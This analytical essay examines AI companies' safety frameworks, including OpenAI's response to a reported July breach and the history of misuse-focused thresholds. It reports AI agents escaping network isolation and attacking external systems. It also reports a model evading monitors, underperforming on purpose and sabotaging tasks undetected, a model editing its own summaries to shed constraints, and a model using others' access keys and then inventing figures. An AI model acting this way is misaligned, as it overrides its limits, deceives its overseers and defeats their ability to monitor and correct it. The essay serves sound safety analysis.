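| | Malicious users | Astra's own unauthorised actions |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Refuse harmful hacking requests, including disguised ones | Respect security restrictions and stay within the assigned task |
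| Further protection | Classifiers, stricter refusals for higher-risk accounts, and limited access to advanced hacking abilities | Monitoring of reasoning and actions that can stop a task |
| Result for GPT-5.6 Sol | Refused 59% of requests designed to get around its safeguards | Tried to reach off-limits targets in 56% of tests |
| Result for Astra | Refused 91.5% | Made no such attempts |

The safeguard most visible to users was restricted access. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that a small group of testers would get the advanced hacking abilities first. The model refused 91.5% of disguised requests, but about one in twelve still got past its training, so the classifiers and access rules remained important.

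OpenAI tested for unauthorised action by giving models the hardest ExploitGym tasks and placing tempting targets in the surrounding infrastructure, to see whether they would attack the targets instead of solving the tasks. It ran the tests without production safeguards, so the 56% does not measure how often GPT-5.6 Sol would do this in ordinary use. Astra solved some of the tasks legitimately, which suggests that it did not avoid the targets simply by giving up.

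The result is good evidence that OpenAI reduced the particular behaviour that led to the July breach, but weaker evidence about misalignment in general. The company modelled the tests on an incident it had already studied, and had trained its newer models with that incident in mind. OpenAI warned that future incidents might look different. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published when it released Astra on 3 September, gives a broader comparison. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, monitors flagged Astra for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour about half as often as GPT-5.6 Sol.

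Astra was also harder to monitor than its predecessor. It had more control over its written reasoning and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and sometimes complete sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI pointed out that these findings came mostly from tests in which it had instructed Astra to hide. But the monitors are supposed to be the backup if alignment training fails, and a model that no longer shared its developers' aims might hide without being told to.

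Astra also had to pass an alignment evaluation before staff could use it internally. OpenAI's 2025 framework had called for safeguards against misalignment at the High level for cybersecurity, but only before large-scale internal use.

### What the threshold added

This gives defenders of the frameworks a good argument. Cybersecurity is usually classed as a misuse risk, yet the Critical rating led OpenAI to strengthen its protections against misaligned behaviour and to delay parts of Astra's development. The framework had committed OpenAI to pausing development at that point, as Fortune noted, and the company did so even though this hurt its own research.

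The breach had a large part in it too. OpenAI told reporters that the new measures were not a reaction to Hugging Face alone, and it often gave both reasons together. But its explanations, and the models each measure covered, suggest roughly this division:

| Measure | What it covered | Main trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Two-week pause in reinforcement learning | The latest models intended for release | The breach |
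| Monitoring of all reinforcement learning and tests that involved tools | Models at GPT-5.6 Sol's level or above | The breach |
| Monitoring of all other use with tools | Astra | The possible Critical rating |
| Strictest security for research work | Astra, and all hacking-related work | The possible Critical rating |
| Monitoring for misaligned actions in the released product | Astra | The Critical rating |

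The broadest monitoring rule can't have come from the Critical threshold, because it covers models that OpenAI had rated only High. If no agent had broken out in July, OpenAI might have introduced strong protections for Astra and still left its less capable models unmonitored during tests.

Those were the models in the July breach. Under the framework then in force, OpenAI could not deploy a High model until it had sufficiently reduced the risks. The framework also required safeguards during development, regardless of release plans, but only for Critical models. The rule about large-scale internal use probably did not cover a hacking test either. The July agents therefore ran with network restrictions, isolation and whatever restraint their training had given them, but without the monitors or production classifiers. No clear rule required OpenAI to use its existing protections during tests.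 It later found that the software and instructions surrounding its public version of ChatGPT could reduce a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

The threshold may also have been too high, or the testing too narrow. In July, agents found unknown flaws and attacked Hugging Face's production systems without human direction, which sounds a lot like the second description of a Critical model. OpenAI had not rated any model Critical. Hugging Face may not have been the kind of hardened target OpenAI had in mind. A single agent may also have been unable to carry out the attack. OpenAI thought that sharing work across separate tests had given the agents abilities well beyond what one could do alone. Assessing agents individually would understate the danger of many working together.

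### Whether a misalignment threshold would have helped

The Preparedness Framework had no misalignment threshold that could have caught the July models. But OpenAI's separate May 2026 framework, written to satisfy regulators, had tiers for loss of control and covered internal models in some cases. In its posts about the breach, OpenAI discusses the Preparedness Framework but does not mention those tiers.

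Anthropic's experience challenges the critics more directly. It had set a threshold for misaligned AI in February, before any of its three incidents. But the threshold depends on access to Anthropic's sensitive systems, and the hacking tests ran on separate infrastructure without that access, so it probably did not apply to them. If it had, it would mainly have required Anthropic to describe the risk in a report. Anthropic's higher estimate of that risk in August may make readers more alert, but it does not prevent a test from running with an open internet connection.

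Google's April framework might also not have covered such tests. Its requirements for stealthy models apply only to external release and high-risk internal work, and a routine test of hacking ability may count as neither.

A different kind of threshold might have worked, one that required OpenAI to stop its tests whenever an agent reached the internet without permission and to tell senior staff before resuming them. An internal team had seen an agent do this about six weeks before the breach. The rule would have required staff only to act on behaviour that somebody had already noticed, not to estimate a model's hidden motives or its chance of causing a catastrophe. OpenAI has since begun to write clearer rules about when staff must escalate a concern, who must respond and who can stop a run or approve restarting it.

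### A second escape, and an 11-day halt

OpenAI soon had to use its new arrangements. On 20 September, a research model in training got past network isolation and gained limited internet access. According to Business Today, the monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* that OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

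The isolation had failed again, but the response was much faster than in July, when the activity continued for days before OpenAI understood it. OpenAI stopped work because of something a model had done, not because a test had shown that the model could help a criminal.

The company reported more cases that month. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* describes an unreleased model that edited the summaries it used to continue its own work, so that it would disregard its normal constraints. OpenAI found 27 instances of summary editing. Another model searched for other people's access keys and used them to look up earnings figures, then invented the figures when it couldn't find them. OpenAI set up a procedure for any employee to flag such behaviour and request its disclosure. The reports describe individual cases and do not show how common the behaviour is.

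### From safety cases to November's safeguards

On 28 September OpenAI proposed requiring developers to write structured safety documents before they continue any leading reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* presented full safety cases, of the kind used for aircraft and nuclear power, as a goal. OpenAI did not claim that its own were already as rigorous.

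The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes several of the guidelines. Under them, developers should avoid rewarding models for cheating, keep tamper-proof records of agents' activity, and install alarms that pause a run automatically. They should also track whether models recognise they are being tested, and set limits that would block further work. Automated graders should not see a model's written reasoning, because training could then teach the model to hide what it is doing.

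This gives misalignment the sort of practical requirements that OpenAI had previously written for misuse. It applies even if nobody has shown that a model can help with a weapon. But the guidelines covered only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, covered those stages too. It described four layers of protection: alignment, sandboxing (which limits what a model can reach), safeguards that block actions, and monitoring. During research, OpenAI relies heavily on containment, and IT之家 reported that its environments for training leading models would have no live internet access. Once staff use a model internally, they can give it access to the internet, their messages and the company's code. Containment then offers less protection, so OpenAI relies more on alignment, blocking safeguards and live monitoring.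 At external release, it has to protect against both misuse and misalignment on a much larger scale.

OpenAI also described Control Room, a system that can stop further output from a research workload within 35 seconds of an instruction. It works through the infrastructure that runs the models, so research teams don't have to build their own way to shut down a task. This is useful if a monitor catches the problem, but Astra's ability to evade monitors suggests that OpenAI can't assume one always will.

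The November post did not replace the Preparedness Framework, and OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version by early December. In late September it was still "working on a framework to codify these practices". The most recent entries on its *Safety* news page in early November were about Control Room and GPT-6 Cyber, a model for security researchers. OpenAI still used the old labels for that model. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported that OpenAI rated the model Critical, up from High for its predecessor. Four months after the breach, OpenAI had changed its practice considerably, but its formal list of thresholds still dated from 2025.

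By then, outsiders were asking for more than OpenAI's own account. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that California had sued OpenAI over 80 incidents that the state's attorney general said showed a "loss of control". OpenAI agreed to let four organisations examine its models and systems from the inside. Apollo Research would study whether models could work covertly against their developers and whether the safeguards would detect this. METR would assess alignment and monitoring on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Both assessments cover evidence that had been the hardest for outsiders to check.

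OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, also proposed thresholds for the whole industry. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reported on 1 December that companies would have to show adequate safeguards before their models passed each agreed level of capability. For the first level, the criteria would focus on people's ability to keep monitoring what a model is doing. A company would therefore have to address misalignment once its model reached a given level of general capability, even if the model could not yet carry out dangerous cyberattacks.

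The proposal has no agreed way to measure that capability yet. OpenAI prefers to start with a combination of perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, and other tests. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity scores are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI also left open who would enforce the limits.

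## Whether the reappraisal caused the emphasis on misuse

Companies explained their thresholds in terms of how soon a danger might arrive, how much damage it could do and how well anyone could test for it. They did not cite doubts about the classic AI risk argument as a reason. Any evidence that the reappraisal influenced them therefore has to be indirect, drawn from the frameworks' sources, the people who wrote the frameworks and the differences between companies.

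### Who makes the claim

The full historical claim is hard to find in print. Critics who think the frameworks neglect misalignment usually blame something else. Mowshowitz, for example, blamed OpenAI's five tests for leaving out dangers that nobody can yet measure. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), calls disaster the most likely result of building superintelligence and finds that companies have no adequate strategy for it. MIRI allows that companies may believe the chance of catastrophe is acceptably low, and invites them to quantify that belief. This challenges companies' current views but does not explain how they formed them. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) gives a different history, in which arguments about national security weakened the standards for acceptable risk.

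Ngo, one of the reappraisers, offers the closest thing to a historical diagnosis in *What just happened?* (2026). He argues that alignment researchers did a great deal to speed up AI development at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic. He blames "pragmatic alignment", in which people justified their work by its expected effects on the world and almost never criticised anyone who abused such justifications. He includes himself in this criticism. He worked at DeepMind and then OpenAI, and once voted down a post about the field's reluctance to challenge powerful companies, probably because he was afraid of alienating OpenAI.

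Ngo's account covers the relevant years and some of the relevant people, but it is about how safety research came to advance AI capabilities, and he doesn't discuss misuse thresholds. It could be extended to them, since a field that avoided criticising companies might also have accepted weak rules on misalignment. Habryka feared something similar in *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?* (2023), where he noted that most people working in AI safety already worked for the companies and said he expected objections like his to carry less weight in future. But deference to companies would probably have weakened every kind of threshold, so it doesn't explain why the ones for misuse turned out stronger.

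The claim is therefore best treated as a reconstruction that links a common complaint about the frameworks to a real shift in opinion a few years earlier. The shift came first, so it could have influenced the frameworks, but so could many other events between 2021 and 2023, including the release of ChatGPT.

### What the founding documents cite

Garfinkel and Dafoe co-wrote the 2023 paper by Shevlane and colleagues, so if the reappraisal's doubts had entered the frameworks through a text, they should appear in that paper. The paper cites the 2018 report on malicious use when it introduces misuse, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe's article only to explain why structural risks are out of scope. It does not cite Garfinkel's talk, Adamczewski's essay or Ngo's 2019 post.

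Shevlane and colleagues' account of misalignment draws on people who had examined the classic argument closely and remained worried. They cite a 2022 paper on alignment and deep learning by Ngo and two others for several of their main points, including the danger that a model behaves well only while it is being tested. They cite Carlsmith when they give the widespread disempowerment of human institutions as an example of extreme harm. They also list five things that alignment tests should look for. Four could have come from the classic argument: whether a model pursues its own long-term goals, seeks power, resists being shut down, or colludes with other AI systems against people. The fifth is whether it resists malicious users. Shevlane and colleagues' paper therefore covers a wider range of dangers, as the reappraisal did, but does not repeat the reappraisal's doubts about takeover.

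METR's proposal of September 2023 doesn't mention the reappraisal either. Its weapons example relies on recent work by biologists, who had argued that language models might remove some of the barriers that held back earlier weapons programmes. Biological weapons had not been among the main scenarios in the 2018 report on malicious use. The danger that frameworks came to treat most thoroughly thus seems to have reached them mainly through biosecurity research.

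The method came from elsewhere too. The Frontier Model Forum traces "threat modelling", the practice of working out how someone might cause harm and what they would need, to cybersecurity and national security. It acknowledges that AI frameworks focus more on misuse than risk management does in other industries. In aviation, for example, engineers mostly try to prevent unintentional failures. Analysts who start by looking for an attacker will find misuse first. The 2018 report had recommended borrowing from computer security, so it might have encouraged this choice, but companies with large security teams had little need for the recommendation.

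The reappraisal could more plausibly have influenced the frameworks through the idea that AI abilities grow gradually, as Christiano had argued in 2018. Testing at intervals and adding safeguards as needed makes much more sense if growth is gradual, because it would offer little protection if AI could leap from harmless to overwhelming between two rounds of tests. With gradual growth, there would also probably be a period when models were dangerous in the hands of a terrorist but too weak to take over by themselves. A policy written for that period would sensibly begin with misuse.

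The idea that the reappraisal caused the emphasis on misuse is conjecture. METR credits Christiano with much of the intellectual content and design of scaling policies, but it doesn't say they came from his views about gradual progress. Even if the connection is real, it would explain only why misuse came first. Christiano thought the risk from rapid AI development was very large, and the gradual view doesn't imply that companies should postpone work on misalignment.

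### Who wrote the frameworks

The people behind the early frameworks came from both AI governance and alignment research, and they worked together closely, as they did on the 2023 paper on extreme risks. Garfinkel and Markus Anderljung were at GovAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI. Toby Shevlane, the lead author, had written for GovAI in January 2022 and was by then at Google DeepMind, as was Dafoe. Jade Leung was at OpenAI, where she helped organise a workshop on dangerous-capability tests in February 2023. Christiano was another of the paper's authors, and Barnes, Hubinger and Shah commented on it.

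Google DeepMind is the only company where someone from the reappraisal clearly helped lead work on a framework. Dafoe did so in 2024 with Shah, an alignment researcher. At OpenAI, the best candidate is Miles Brundage, who had led the 2018 report on malicious use. By March 2022 he was first author of an OpenAI article on the safety and misuse of language models. That makes it plausible that the 2018 report influenced OpenAI's thinking about misuse, but it is not evidence that Brundage chose the thresholds in the Preparedness Framework or thought misalignment unlikely.

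The frameworks' origins in alignment research are easier to trace. Barnes's team began its tests at an organisation Christiano founded, and became independent as METR in December 2023. METR credits Karnofsky and Chris Painter with helping to frame its proposal. Anthropic credited the team with the idea of a scaling policy, and Hubinger helped draft Anthropic's own. Most of these people took AI takeover very seriously but still produced a policy whose safeguards were mainly directed at misuse, so doubt about takeover was not necessary for that emphasis.

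Personal links are weak evidence because people change their minds and rarely decide a company's policy alone. Amodei had co-written early work on both accidents and misuse, so a historian could cite him in support of either account.

### Twelve companies compared

If the reappraisal caused the emphasis on misuse, companies with little connection to the researchers and funders who took part in the reappraisal should emphasise misuse less. Many of those people belonged to the effective altruism movement or worked closely with it. Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and NVIDIA had comparatively few ties to the movement. The table sorts the threats that *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists for each company as of December 2025.

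| Company | Misuse and other harmful uses | Autonomy or automated AI research | Misalignment or loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | CBRN; cyber operations, still under study | AI research | Not listed |
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical; cyber | Self-improvement | Not listed |
| Google DeepMind | CBRN; cyber; manipulation | AI research | Misalignment |
| Microsoft | CBRN; cyber | Advanced autonomy, including AI research | Not listed |
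| Amazon | CBRN; cyber | AI research | Not listed |
| Meta | Chemical and biological; cyber | Not listed | Not listed |
| Magic | Biological; cyber | AI research; replication | Not listed |
| xAI | CBRN and cyber weapons | Not listed | Loss of control |
| Naver | Misuse, such as biochemical weapons | Not listed | Loss of control |
| G42 | Biological; cyber | Not listed | Not listed |
| NVIDIA | CBRN; cyber; manipulation; discrimination | Not listed | Not listed |
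| Cohere | Malware; child sexual exploitation; discrimination; insecure code | Not listed | Not listed |

None of the four companies with few ties to the movement lists misalignment or loss of control. Meta and NVIDIA don't list autonomy either. Meta mentions automated AI research only as something that could make a model's other abilities more dangerous. Amazon has a threshold for it, but justifies it partly by saying that automated research could speed up the development of better weapons and hacking methods. Microsoft is the exception, because its autonomy thresholds don't depend on an attacker. A model reaches the "High" level if it can complete general tasks that would take a person several days and can recover from complicated errors.

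By contrast, the three companies with the closest ties to AI safety research all have thresholds for automated research, and Google DeepMind has a separate section on misalignment. The companies furthest from the reappraisal therefore focus on misuse at least as much as those closest to it.

This is fairly good evidence against the claim, but the companies did not choose independently. Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and NVIDIA wrote their frameworks after Anthropic and OpenAI had published theirs. Microsoft had also invested heavily in OpenAI, and Amazon in Anthropic. If the reappraisal had influenced the first frameworks, later companies could have copied their emphasis on misuse without having heard of the reappraisal.

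Copying doesn't explain the whole pattern, though. A company that simply copied Anthropic or OpenAI would have included automated AI research, but Meta, G42, NVIDIA and Cohere don't list it as a separate threat. The categories they kept resemble familiar problems of security or product safety, and Cohere doesn't list weapons of mass destruction at all. Naver and xAI do name loss of control, so distance from the AI safety movement doesn't always lead a company to ignore it.

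The comparison also leaves out companies without a framework. The Future of Life Institute compared companies against the European Union's Code of Practice and found no public safety framework for three major Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. The table therefore covers only companies that had already accepted the idea of publishing a framework.

### Where the reappraisers had most influence

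Differences between the leading companies provide another test. If the reappraisers had steered companies away from misalignment, Google DeepMind should have emphasised it least, because Dafoe helped lead the work there.

This was roughly true of its first framework. But within nine months the company added a section on misalignment, and by the end of 2025 it was the only one of the twelve to list misalignment by name. In 2026 it attached firmer requirements to that category.

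These changes are hard to explain if the reappraisers had taught the company to discount misalignment. Shah and other alignment researchers might have brought them about, or they might have happened despite Dafoe, so one company's example can't settle the question. But Dafoe had wanted the structural perspective to complement the others, and a framework that gradually covers more kinds of danger is consistent with that.

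GovAI's work is another useful check, since Garfinkel worked there. Its *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* argues that work on AI and biology has concentrated too much on intentional misuse and should pay more attention to accidents. If a laboratory used AI to run many more experiments and one of them released a dangerous pathogen by mistake, a framework limited to whether the model can help a terrorist would not cover this risk. The accidents GovAI describes are mostly human errors, not misaligned AI, but the paper is still not what one would expect from an organisation that had taught the industry to think mainly about misuse.

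### Measurement

The difficulty of measuring misalignment explains part of the pattern better than the reappraisal does. One problem is that writers define loss of control differently. Apollo Research reviewed these definitions and found that some writers mean the loss of reliable direction or oversight, while others mean a situation with no clear way to regain control. A company could meet the first definition and be far from meeting the second, so a threshold would depend heavily on which definition it chose.

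California's law and the European Code both cover loss of control, but *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) finds that neither defines the term completely enough to guide consistent oversight. It proposes a narrower definition for AI that companies use internally, under which people have lost control if they can no longer reliably limit, check, reverse or stop the changes AI makes. An engineer could test parts of this definition, for example by trying to undo a week of the AI's changes. But the paper appeared in June 2026, almost three years after the first framework.

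Safeguards differ in the same way as tests. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load bearing*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that preventing misuse through a company's own interface is much easier than preventing misalignment. A company that wanted to publish requirements it could meet therefore had a reason to start with misuse, even if it considered misalignment the greater danger.

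Measurement only partly explains the emphasis on misuse. Early tests of replication were more exact than tests of weapons knowledge, yet autonomy thresholds often had weaker consequences. For misalignment, companies lacked both a trustworthy test of a model's intentions and a safeguard to require if a model failed it. The measurement explanation is therefore stronger for misalignment than for autonomy.

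Someone who attributes the emphasis on misuse to earlier doubts about misalignment could reply, perhaps rightly, that researchers would have had better tests for misalignment if they had worked on those instead. But it isn't clear that more effort would have produced a usable threshold by 2023. Barnes's team was working on takeover before there were any frameworks, and Hubinger thought the obstacle was that nobody understood models well enough.

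### Governments, imitation and commercial interest

Governments gave companies another reason to concentrate on weapons. Peppin et al. (2025) describe how biological risk appeared in President Biden's executive order, the European AI Act and the summits at Bletchley and Seoul. The executive order, which President Trump later rescinded, set a lower computing threshold for reporting models trained mainly on biological sequences than for reporting other models. An earlier version of the same paper, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), notes that the American and British AI safety institutes were developing their own biological tests. Companies could then share the work with officials who understood the danger.

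The timing limits how much government interest can explain. Anthropic published its policy before the executive order and the Bletchley summit, so neither can have caused its first thresholds. Amodei had already spoken to the Senate about biological weapons in July 2023, which suggests that companies and governments influenced each other. Governments asked about more than misuse. The White House commitments of that month mentioned models that copy themselves, and a later national security memorandum directed the American institute to test whether models could automate the development of other dangerous models. Government interest probably made biology more prominent, but governments did not require companies to neglect autonomy.

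Imitation best explains why the frameworks became so similar. In June 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All except Meta listed some version of the same three threats: weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. Of the six non-members in the table, only Magic listed all three.

The criteria converged too. In June 2025 the Forum recommended frameworks for dangers that are credible, severe, made worse by AI compared with existing tools, and either sudden or irreversible. These are close to four of the five tests OpenAI had published two months earlier. Companies were clearly reading one another's work, as OpenAI had said that Meta's framework partly informed its list. The Forum said one reason companies could agree on these dangers is that governments in different countries generally recognise them and some already fall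 under international law. For example, a treaty bans biological weapons, but no comparable treaty covers misaligned AI.

The Frontier Model Forum later developed the misuse side in more detail. Its *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) sorts the available safeguards against biological misuse, based on discussions among its members and with biosecurity experts. A company that joined the effort late could start from that list, although the Forum also counted advanced autonomous behaviour as one of its areas of consensus. Imitation can explain how an emphasis spreads, but not why the first companies emphasised misuse or why Google DeepMind moved away from the others on misalignment.

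Commercial interest may also have contributed to the emphasis on misuse, though this is mostly conjecture. Ngo recalls that OpenAI's early work on what he calls "product safety" grew out of a wish to stop people from using GPT-2 to write pornography, especially pornography involving children. The company later built filters and monitors for its products, which many of its alignment researchers saw as a step towards protecting against much larger dangers. If Ngo is right, a misuse threshold required the company to extend something its business already needed. A strict misalignment threshold might have stopped researchers from using their best model.

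That is a plausible motive, but it is not evidence that anyone acted on it. Misuse safeguards are also expensive and annoy legitimate customers, such as biologists whose questions resemble an attacker's. A company that cared only about sales might have preferred vague thresholds for everything.

Measurement and imitation have the best support among these explanations, and government interest helps explain why biology became so prominent. Together they would probably have produced much the same list even if nobody had questioned the classic argument. The reappraisal may still have made the list easier to accept, particularly for people who had once thought of AI risk only as takeover. But its direct influence seems small, and the legacy claim is weakest for the companies with the fewest links to the reappraisal.

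### How the emphasis could outlast its cause

Companies might have kept concentrating on misuse after their original reason for doing so had weakened, whatever that reason was. Tests are the clearest example. Ho and Berg point out that benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions, are the only biological tests whose results people can easily compare across companies and over time. One of the most common is the Virology Capabilities Test, which the research organisation SecureBio made to measure how well models solve problems in laboratory work. Once several companies have reported scores on it, a new company has a reason to use it too, because nobody could compare its results with theirs if it invented its own test.

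Funding can strengthen this habit. In March 2025 Open Philanthropy recommended $37,000 for a study of how experts perform on the virology test (*SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements*, 2025). It recorded the grant under its programme on risks from advanced AI, although it also had a biosecurity programme. The grant is small, but knowing how experts perform makes a model's score more useful, and a more useful test is easier to build a threshold around. xAI also worked with SecureBio on the internal benchmark that xAI's limit for biology and chemistry is based on.

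Specialist staff could have a similar effect. A company that hires virologists to write tests will have people who can improve those tests, notice new biological dangers and argue for more work on them. If nobody at the company has the job of deciding when a model is too misaligned to use, that subject will have fewer advocates when the framework is revised. How much this happened is conjecture, because companies seldom publish how many people work on each danger. In 2023, though, METR predicted that the practices companies developed under scaling policies, and the people who carried them out, would become valuable for later regulation.

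Regulation has both preserved and corrected the emphasis on misuse. The European Code and California's law cover weapons and cyberattacks, as companies already did, but they also require developers to consider loss of control. That requirement pushed OpenAI to write tiers for loss of control, which its main framework did not track. The Code still kept the companies' preference for testing what a model can do. Under it, developers define measurable risk tiers in terms of capabilities and may add a model's propensities. A developer can therefore write a tier for loss of control that describes how well a model could evade its monitors but sets no limit on how often it tries.
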